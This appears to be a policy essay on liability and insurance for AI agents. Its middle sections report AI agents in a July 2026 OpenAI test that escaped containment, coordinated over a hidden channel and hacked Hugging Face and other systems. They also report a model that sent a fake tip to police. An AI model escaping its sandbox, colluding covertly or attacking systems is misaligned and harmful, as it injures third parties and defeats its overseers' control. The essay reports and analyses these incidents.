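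The caps would also have to apply almost everywhere, because a developer could otherwise move abroad. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Countries in the agreement could refuse to sell to those outside it. But he acknowledges that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want "isn't great". The United States and China would each have to decide independently that superintelligence was uncontrollable. His comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partly reassuring, since that treaty let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, while his would require the leading AI powers to limit themselves.

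For a supporter of d/acc, the strongest objection to the caps is that they concentrate power. Aguirre admits that, within a country, they look "a lot like a nationalization of computation". He replies that the monitors would see only how much computation a company used, not its data or models, and that this is safer than a government merging with an AI company. He also argues that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, in a company, a government or the machine itself, and that people could no more control it than a fern could control General Motors. Whether this justifies the caps depends on how likely one thinks it is that someone will soon build superintelligence without them. A reader who thinks it unlikely would see little benefit to justify creating a powerful licensing agency.

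### The proposal since 2025

Politicians have mostly taken up a simpler idea, a ban on superintelligence. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, lists an open letter of October 2025 whose signatories ranged from Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that has given congressional offices its own draft bill. The draft would allow other AI development, so it would probably leave the office agent on sale. Miotti mentions neither compute caps nor liability that rises with autonomy.

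The leaders of several AI companies called for "pacing" development in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but wrote that the situation required practical solutions.

In March 2025 Aguirre described general AI as still mostly tool-like, largely because it wasn't competent enough for people to trust it with complex actions, though he already rated o3 as strong in intelligence. Many developers now use agents every week, and an agent built on a general model as intelligent as o3 could meet all three of his conditions. If legislators adopted his test today, they might have to decide whether to withdraw products already on the market.

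In July 2025 Aguirre said his "job one" was to persuade decision-makers that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, because the agreement between the United States and China depends on both governments believing it. His next long essay, *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it. The Future of Life Institute published an interview with him, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, on 2 December 2026.

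## Who pays when an agent causes harm: the Hugging Face break-in

Buterin and Aguirre both count on courts to make somebody pay when AI does damage, but disagree about who. This became a practical question in July 2026, when a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, failed. A large group of agents got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and is where Mitchell and three colleagues wrote their case against fully autonomous agents.

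### What happened in July

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of hacking problems used to score models. MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* reports that the models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages over a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to a lawsuit described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the data on Hugging Face's servers would have helped the agents score better.

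The attack lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts OpenAI's claim that it found out only when Hugging Face raised the alarm days later. Hugging Face's security team then spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to Volny's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, a Czech news report.

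California alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases, and attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

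Other developers have also disclosed breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. By early October, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for people building cybersecurity tools and for complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI did not publicly agree to either request at the time.

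Public officials acted first. In a letter on 3 August, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI and urged it to stop this kind of testing until it could show the testing was safe (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama followed on 21 August with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information.

The first lawsuit came on 29 September from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group in New York. LASST claims it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It is asking a California court for an injunction forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

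California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the first state to do so over the attacks. It accuses the company of unfair competition, partly for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards. It also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which means endangering a whole community rather than one victim. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had added safeguards and published technical reports, and objected that California had singled it out for risks the whole field faces. No court had ruled on the case when IBTimes UK reported on it.

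Neither lawsuit includes a claim for OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face for its two weeks of work. California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, and the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 losses of control, or about $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the July attack. The injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than either sum, because it could change how the company tests its models.

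### What Hugging Face would have to prove

If Hugging Face changed its mind, it could try several kinds of claim. Most of them were developed for harm done by people or by things that don't act, and an agent fits neither description well.

Negligence looks like the most promising claim. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused a loss the law compensates. It wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in, because the claim concerns what OpenAI's staff did. California has already made much of this argument, alleging that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped.

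A court would still have little to compare OpenAI's conduct with, because there is no long-established practice for testing agents that can hack. OpenAI could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. It called the incident "unprecedented", while California calls it "entirely foreseeable". Each public breakout makes that argument weaker for later developers.

Getting evidence is also difficult. Hugging Face knows what happened on its own servers. It reviewed more than 17,000 actions there with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after commercial AI tools refused to help because they couldn't tell an investigation from an attack. But OpenAI holds the records of what its staff knew and what the agents did before they reached Hugging Face. A court could order the company to hand them over, though only after somebody sued. Li, an actuary, describes a more basic problem in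 *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, which is that agents in general keep thin records and may behave differently when someone reruns the same task.

Even a successful claim might not be worth much. If ten engineers, each paid $1,000 a day, spent ten working days on the clean-up, the bill would be $100,000. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so Hugging Face would have to show that the attack damaged its data or other property.

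In a product liability claim, the victim must prove that a product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. Under strict liability, the maker pays even if it was careful. One obstacle is that American law hasn't settled whether software is a product. Families of people harmed by chatbots are testing the question, and MLex, a legal news service, describes a case over a death that combines strict liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn. A New Jersey bill would classify chatbots as products, but neither house had passed it by 10 November, according to The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). The bill would protect a chatbot's users, so it wouldn't help Hugging Face, which wasn't using the models that attacked it.

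OpenAI could also defend against a product liability claim by arguing that it wasn't selling anything. The agents were running in its own laboratory, and one of the models was a prototype it never meant to release. Product liability would work better against a developer whose agent did the same damage while working for a paying customer.

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the rule for explosives, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness. But it would have to persuade a judge that testing hacking agents is such an activity. American judges usually ask, among other things, whether the activity carries a high risk of serious harm, whether the risk remains even when people take reasonable care, and whether the activity is common. OpenAI could point out that most professional programmers now use agents every week. Hugging Face would reply that very few companies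 run hundreds of agents on hacking problems with the protections off.

Evidence that OpenAI was careless would help Hugging Face prove negligence, but it would also suggest that a careful company could have run the same test safely. That would weaken the argument that the activity is dangerous however carefully anyone does it. Some security researchers, for example, blame a misconfigured test environment, which is a human error. Aguirre wants legislatures to declare advanced autonomous AI abnormally dangerous, which would take the decision away from individual judges.

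Hugging Face could also argue that OpenAI is liable for its agents as an employer is for its staff. An employer must usually pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if it supervised them well. Li thinks there is no serious dispute that this principle applies to AI, and cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. They argue that because AI agents have no intentions, the law places responsibility on the people or companies they act for. In 2024 a California court let a case proceed against Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the software had acted as the employer's agent.

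Employers are liable because an employee did something wrongful, and many wrongs depend on what the person knew or intended. A court that decides the break-in was OpenAI's act may still have to ask whether it was careless or deliberate. Employers can also escape liability when the employee was doing something unrelated to the job. A developer might make the same argument about an agent that left its test environment.

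California has ruled out part of that argument. Under AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST and California are both suing in the state's courts, and LASST relies on AB 316. Even under this law, the victim must prove every part of the claim, and the company may argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

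Liability for a break-in under computer-misuse law depends mostly on what someone knew or intended. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and California's requires that the defendant knowingly entered a system without permission. LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding finding out. Missing a warning is usually not enough, so LASST would have to show that someone at OpenAI chose not to look.

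Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this leaves a gap. He warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Li and Weil can both be right, because a court can know whose agent it was and still find that nobody had the state of mind that the crime requires.

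### When the agent belongs to a customer

OpenAI developed the models, ran them and set their task, so nobody else could share the blame. With a commercial agent, more than one company could be blamed. Suppose the furniture maker's office agent can't find an invoice, so it searches the timber supplier's accounts for a copy without permission. The supplier could blame the developer that trained the model, the company that hosts it, or the furniture maker that gave the agent the job.

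Martin Hilbert, who teaches communication at the University of California, Davis, proposes assigning blame by tracing the decisions people made at each stage: the goal the developer set, the training, the permissions and safeguards at deployment, the user's instructions, and the monitoring afterwards. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* summarises his paper. In the furniture maker's case, the developer might have rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any route, and the hosting company might have given it more access than it needed. The furniture maker asked only for an invoice and would probably bear the least blame, though under Buterin's proposal the supplier would sue the furniture maker first.

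Hilbert offers a way to organise the question, but courts would still have to decide how much each company pays. Several small shares also deter less than one large one, unless each company can be made to pay the whole sum, as Aguirre proposes.

### New laws for rogue agents

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. This approach depends on existing law making developers pay, and the obstacles Hugging Face would face are a reason to doubt that it does.

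A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they had failed to put reasonable limits on their models’ hacking abilities. A victim could then argue about whether the limits were reasonable instead of what anyone at the company knew or intended. Roll Call’s *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley is at odds with much of his party on this issue.

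Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further in October with a draft called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties such as Hugging Face to sue, and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft comes closest to the strict liability that Aguirre wants.

Both proposals face a new Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. A bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but that it is still unclear how lawmakers will respond.

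Such laws are hard to draft, even with a recent example. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so the bill might not have applied to it.

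The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. If a case is so technical that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect once the victim shows that one is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. These rules address the problems of proof that make it hard to sue over harm caused by agents.

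They would have been of little use to Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under the directive, for injury and for damage to property or data that they don't use purely for professional purposes. A company also has a defence if it never put its product on the market, which a developer could use for an internal prototype.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases that depend on fault, and both businesses and individuals could have used it. In some cases a court would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. European businesses attacked by somebody else's agent must therefore rely mainly on ordinary national law.

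### A harm too large to pay for

Even if legislators solved all these problems of proof, so that every victim of an agent won in court, liability would still fail for the largest harms because the developer could not pay the full damages. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has agents with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million, a twentieth of the harm.

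Suppose better containment would cost $300 million a year and halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $25 million, so a rational developer wouldn't buy it, even if the legal damages were higher.

The figures are invented, but damage on this scale is conceivable. Weil cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), published a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, argues that even unlimited liability after such a catastrophe would give developers too little reason to prevent it, because the money to pay damages wouldn't exist and, in the worst cases, there might be no working courts. Compulsory insurance could make more money available, but no private insurer could cover $16 trillion.

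### Charging for near misses

Weil has long proposed that courts should act earlier, when an agent causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would compensate the victim for the small harm and, on top of compensation, pay punitive damages large enough to make it bear the cost of the catastrophe its practices nearly caused.

In the example, $950 million of the $1 billion in expected harm is missing from the developer's calculations each year. If near misses happen once every 20 years, there are 50 for every catastrophe, so the award for each is a fiftieth of the $950 billion that the developer couldn't pay, or $19 billion. That averages $950 million a year, which is the missing amount. If the better containment also halved the number of near misses, it would now save the developer $500 million a year, and the $300 million would be worth spending.

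The size of the award depends on how often near misses happen.

| Near misses come once in | Award that closes the gap | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $9.5 billion | Yes |
| 20 years | $19 billion | Yes |
| 50 years | $47.5 billion | Barely |
| 100 years | $95 billion | No |

The method therefore works only for catastrophes preceded by fairly frequent warnings. If an AI system behaved well until the day it caused a disaster, there would be nothing to charge for in advance.

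The break-in is a plausible candidate for such an award. Weil points out that it involved weakened safeguards and broken containment, the same failures that the gravest scenarios would involve. A large award would also give victims a reason to sue. Hugging Face has little to gain from a case worth $100,000 because a lawsuit might cost more than that.

### Would courts get it right?

Lawsuits are slow compared with AI development. California filed its case four months after the attack and complained that OpenAI still hadn't handed over detailed information about the other incidents. A trial and appeals could take years, by which time the company will have replaced the models several times. The prospect of an award can influence a developer long before a judgment, but only if the developer believes the award will come.

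Weil's remedy also makes the problem of causation worse. The victim in an ordinary case must prove that the developer caused the actual harm. In a near-miss case, a jury must also estimate how likely a far worse outcome was, with no record of AI catastrophes to consult. If jurors thought that one in 50 such break-ins would end in a $1 trillion disaster, the award would be $19 billion. If they thought one in 5,000, it would be $190 million. Reasonable experts could disagree by that much about the attack on Hugging Face, particularly if they also disagreed about whether it was a novel danger or a badly configured test. A developer facing such a wide range of possible awards might take too much care, or treat the award as bad luck.

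Existing law on punitive damages would also be an obstacle. In California a victim must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, so carelessness alone isn't enough. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. On a loss of $100,000, that would usually limit them to less than $1 million. Weil's supporters can cite a 1993 case in which the same court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme might have done. An award of $19 billion would probably still need legislation.

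The worst side effect would be secrecy. Near misses come to light partly because companies report them, although CNA reports that independent researchers discovered some of this year's breakouts before the developers disclosed them. A developer that expected to pay $19 billion for each near miss would have a strong reason to hide them. If only half became known, the award would have to double to $38 billion to have the same effect, and if only a quarter did, it would have to be $76 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Near-miss damages would therefore need a duty to report incidents, with a penalty for concealment larger than the award.

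### Tools or careful agents?

Current law mostly rewards making agents careful, because a developer that meets the negligence standard can keep building them. The Hawley-Murphy bill would have the same effect, because it calls for reasonable limits on hacking ability and does not require a person to approve each step. OpenAI followed this pattern after the break-in. It paused some of its work, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and reviewed what its models had been doing, but it did not give up agents.

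Product liability could favour tools in one way. An American victim often has to show that a safer design was feasible to prove that a design is defective. The timber supplier in the earlier example could argue that the software should have asked the bookkeeper before it entered anyone else's system, which would make it slightly more like a tool. Courts would be much less likely to accept that the developer should have sold an invoice reader instead. They don't normally find a motorcycle defective because a car would have been safer, and the developer would reply that customers bought an agent because they wanted the work done for them.

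Strict liability combined with near-miss awards could favour tools more strongly, depending on how much more profit agents bring in. Suppose the $50 billion developer could remove all its catastrophic risk by selling only tools. If it earned $400 million a year less from tools, ordinary liability wouldn't persuade it to switch, since switching would save only $50 million. With near-miss awards, switching would save $1 billion, so it would probably switch. But if agents brought in an extra $3 billion a year, it would keep selling them and pay the awards. Economists would regard that as the right outcome, because the agents would be worth more than the expected harm. People who support the tool-only norm because they fear an irreversible loss of human control would disagree, since no sum of money could restore that control.

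Liability at least avoids the gatekeeper that supporters of d/acc object to, as long as courts only award damages. No one needs permission to build an agent, and the many judges and juries who decide cases afterwards can't easily act together to shut a developer out. An injunction, however, can stop a developer from building. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. A judge who granted such a request would have the same power over the company as a licensing agency that had refused it a licence, though the order would apply to one defendant, rest on evidence about its conduct and be open to appeal.

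## What insurers did about AI agents in 2025 and 2026

A company that may be liable for its AI agent's mistakes can often insure against them. Insurance for AI was largely voluntary in 2025 and 2026, so the market showed what happens to agents when nobody has to buy or sell coverage. Large insurers mostly pulled back and asked for permission to stop covering AI, but a few specialists began to insure agents. Researchers proposed charging more for agents that act more independently.

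### Silent cover

Suppose the furniture maker's agent writes on a trade website that a supplier sells stolen timber, and the supplier sues for defamation. The furniture maker can probably claim on its general liability policy, the standard cover for a business that injures people, damages their property or defames them. The policy doesn't mention AI, so nothing in it rules the claim out, a situation insurers call silent cover.

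*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" as of March, meaning that policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures agents, and the co-authors include people at insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC gains if companies believe their existing policies are inadequate. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) notes that some people in the industry have asked whether the report's warnings are overstated.

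Silent cover worries insurers because they charge nothing for it. An insurer that sets premiums by revenue collects no more from the furniture maker when an agent takes over the payments, and it may not know about the change. It also can't easily add up the risk across its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for over 80% of the market for business access to AI models, so one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurers depend on claims arriving separately, so that premiums from customers who don't claim can cover the losses of those who do.

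The law firm Fenwick compares silent AI cover with "silent cyber", in which companies claimed for hacking losses on policies that predated the problem. Insurers eventually excluded those losses and sold cyber insurance separately.

Silent cover also favours agents over tools. The furniture maker pays the same premium whether the bookkeeper directs every step or the agent does everything, and if the agent gets the firm sued, the insurer pays most of the bill. That weakens the incentive Buterin hoped to create by making users liable.

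### The retreat

In the United States, insurers need state regulators' approval for many changes to standard policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relays the Financial Times, names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among those that asked to exclude AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims over it would probably increase. WR Berkley's exclusion is the most sweeping, ruling out claims over any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in Afroze, 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*). The exclusion applies to policies that protect directors, pay for professional mistakes or cover people who manage money for others.

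Most insurers use forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), an industry body. Its wording underlies roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to an estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to attach three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI, described in an insurance agency's guide, *Insurers start excluding AI risk in some policies*. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover harm from a company's products and finished work.

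The first two forms would probably affect the furniture maker like this.

| What happens | Ordinary general liability policy | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts the claim about stolen timber | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| An AI tool drafts the same claim and the bookkeeper posts it | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| The agent overheats a timber kiln and fire spreads to a neighbour | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays |
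| The agent sends $4,800 to a fraudster | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

ISO's exclusions treat the tool and the agent the same because ISO defines generative AI by its "ability to create content or responses". Trout and colleagues object that this lumps together systems that answer and wait with systems that plan and act. The $4,800 loss was never covered, since general liability policies don't usually pay for purely financial losses. An office agent's typical mistakes fall under cyber, crime or professional liability policies, where exclusions like WR Berkley's matter more than ISO's. Courts haven't yet settled how broadly to read any of these exclusions.

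More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to the news site The Information. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Regulators check that insurers stay solvent and treat customers fairly, but they generally don't tell insurers which risks to cover, so the approval rate doesn't mean that regulators consider AI dangerous.

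Insurers also don't have to use an approved exclusion. In July a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected rapid adoption in most kinds of policy, but said nobody yet knew what each insurer would do. That should become clearer as customers renew their policies. Professional liability insurers moved sooner. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 their policies went from not mentioning AI to either addressing it expressly or excluding it outright.

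### Who sells cover for AI

Exclusions create customers for specialist insurers. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects "repurchase demand" from companies that want to buy back the coverage they have lost. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) surveys the products on offer, mostly from public marketing material because few insurers publish their full policy wording.

| Seller | Product | When it pays |
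|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Separate AI liability policy, backed by the Lloyd's market | The AI makes a serious error and someone suffers harm, even if nobody hacked it |
| Vouch | Addition to the professional liability policies of technology companies | A customer loses money through a wrong or discriminatory result |
| Mosaic, with Munich Re | Performance guarantee | A model misses an agreed level of accuracy |
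| HSB | Addition for small businesses that use AI | Somebody sues over injury, damage or advertising |
| Chaucer and Armilla | Linked cyber, technology and AI policies | Several causes overlap; the insurers agree in advance how to divide the loss |

Established insurers are also adding AI to existing policies. CFC, for example, put explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026.

Sellers publish few prices. PYMNTS reports that standalone policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, with limits (the most the insurer will pay) of $2 million to $50 million. The $48 million loss in the earlier example, a fraud on 10,000 customers of one office agent, would nearly exhaust the largest of these policies. AI developers are underinsured. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement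 from its own funds.

### How an agent gets certified and insured

AIUC introduced AIUC-1, a standard for business agents, in 2025 and revises it every quarter. The standard follows much the same model that Trout and colleagues describe for how certification and insurance should work together.

When the developer of an office agent applies, an auditor first examines the agent's safeguards, such as filters on what it reads and writes, limits on the software it can use, and arrangements for a person to take over. The auditor also reviews the developer's incident plans and customer contracts. AIUC-1 is quite specific about some safeguards. To limit invented answers, for example, it prescribes filters that check an answer against its sources, and citations that users can see.

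Outside testers then measure how often the agent fails at normal work, such as matching invoices to orders. They also red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave, perhaps with a fake supplier email that tells it to change an account number. AIUC-1 sets scores that the agent must reach, unlike the international standard ISO 42001 or the American government's AI Risk Management Framework. Under Trout and colleagues' model, the developer gets time to fix any weaknesses before a second round. After that, testers repeat their work about every quarter and the auditor returns every year.

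An underwriter uses the results to decide whether to insure the agent and at what price. The underwriter should also ask whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much a person oversees it, and how open-ended its work is. A developer that doesn't fix the agent's weaknesses may pay more or lose its cover, and a lapsed certificate can give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

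Standalone policies typically cover invented answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation, but a large gap remains. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure of the underlying model, because such a failure could hit all their customers at once. AIUC-1 doesn't cover the model's supplier either. If a new version of a model made every office agent built on it misread account numbers, the agents' developers might have no cover, or might argue with their insurers for months about whether the model or their own settings had caused the losses.

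AIUC writes the standard, arranges for agents to be certified against it and sells the insurance. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers judge safety better than ordinary auditors because an insurer that approves a bad agent has to pay the claims. This holds as long as whoever approves the agent bears a large share of the losses. A firm that earned more from certificates than it lost on claims would have a reason to be lenient.

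This process makes agents safer without turning them into tools. The safeguards include a way to hand a problem to a person, but an agent can pass without anyone approving each payment. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask about a practice that would go further, the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three risky abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and either communicating with outsiders or making important changes inside the company. The furniture maker's agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, sees the accounts and sends money. Under the rule, it could read the emails and the accounts, but the bookkeeper would have to make the payment.

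### Charging more for autonomy

Insurers could favour tools by charging less for them, but they would need a way to measure autonomy. Boddy and Joseph want to measure it from a model's internal activity. They would train a probe, a simple classifier, on that activity while the model worked through tasks with many steps. The probe would learn to recognise, for example, when the model was persisting with a goal despite obstacles. A developer could then push the activity in the opposite direction and pay a lower premium for lower autonomy. Even if this worked, it would miss much of what an insurer cares about, since a low-autonomy model with access to a bank account can lose more money than a high-autonomy one that only answers questions.

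Zhu would look instead at what the system has permission to change. He describes a range from assistants that only produce text, through copilots that prepare actions for a person to approve, to agents that act by themselves, groups of agents, and agents that control machines. The same model might cost much more to insure inside a payment system than as a drafting assistant. Zhu calls autonomy a "first-order rating variable", meaning one of the main factors that should determine the price. Permissions are also easier to check than a model's internal activity, because an insurer can ask to see the settings.

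*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) estimates losses from traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. The software labels each action as, for example, reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores how hard the action is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly someone could attribute a loss to it. The first score multiplies all the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Fixed rules combine the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate a claim.

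In a simulation of 25,000 tasks for four types of customer, the method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 for charging one price per product. With a flat price, customers who had little at stake subsidized those whose agents handled money. Many of the low-stakes customers would have left, which would have raised the price for everyone else.

Those figures make the method look better than the evidence warrants, because Xu and colleagues calculated the simulated losses by their own rules and had no real insurance claims to compare them with. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels they checked, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On 5,000 coding tasks, a trace-based score predicted failure only modestly well, ranking a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time.

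Xu and colleagues' results on human review are more useful for the tool-only norm. Accurate prices alone did not reduce the worst losses. The researchers then used 1,000 real traces of coding agents to model a rule that intervenes only when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of the check. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The rule sent 18.8% of tasks for review, while a panel of AI reviewers had to look at 51.3% to provide the same protection. An insurer that applied the rule would require people to check risky actions but would also have a reason to let the agent do the rest alone. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage because constant human review weakens the economic case for automation.

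They limit the method to agents with fixed tasks and permissions, because an insurer can't compare the records of an agent that sets its own goals. Insurers who followed this advice would refuse to insure open-ended agents in the ordinary way. That would support a looser norm such as Aguirre's, which accepts narrow and controllable agents.

### A worked premium

Xu and colleagues calculate the premium for a single task by adding two amounts. The first is the expected claim plus a percentage, which would normally go towards costs and profit. The second is a share of the average claim in the worst 5% of cases, because the insurer has to keep money ready for those cases. The same formula works for a year's cover.

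Suppose a larger furniture company has an agent that pays its suppliers. Each year there is a 2% chance of a fraud that costs the insurer $100,000. If a person approved each payment, the chance would fall to 0.4%. The percentage is 25%, and the insurer charges 30% of the average claim in the worst 5% of years. The figures are invented, though 30% is one of the values Xu and colleagues tried.

| | Agent pays by itself | A person approves each payment |
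|---|---|---|
| Expected claim | $2,000 | $400 |
| Expected claim plus 25% | $2,500 | $500 |
| Average claim in the worst 5% of years | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 30% of that average | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| Premium | $14,500 | $2,900 |

Having an employee approve each payment would save the company $11,600 a year in premiums. If the agent makes 3,000 payments a year and each approval takes two minutes of a $40-an-hour employee's time, the approvals cost $4,000, so it is cheaper to keep a person in charge. At 12,000 payments the approvals cost $16,000, and it is cheaper to pay the higher premium and let the agent work alone. Pricing by autonomy therefore protects human control much less when an agent makes many small decisions than when each decision matters a lot.

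Most of the $14,500 is for bad years. An insurer with thousands of unrelated customers could charge less for bad years, since few customers would suffer a fraud in the same year, and the difference between the two premiums would shrink. If the customers all used the same model, however, their losses might come in the same year and the charge would have to stay high.

### Brake or accelerator?

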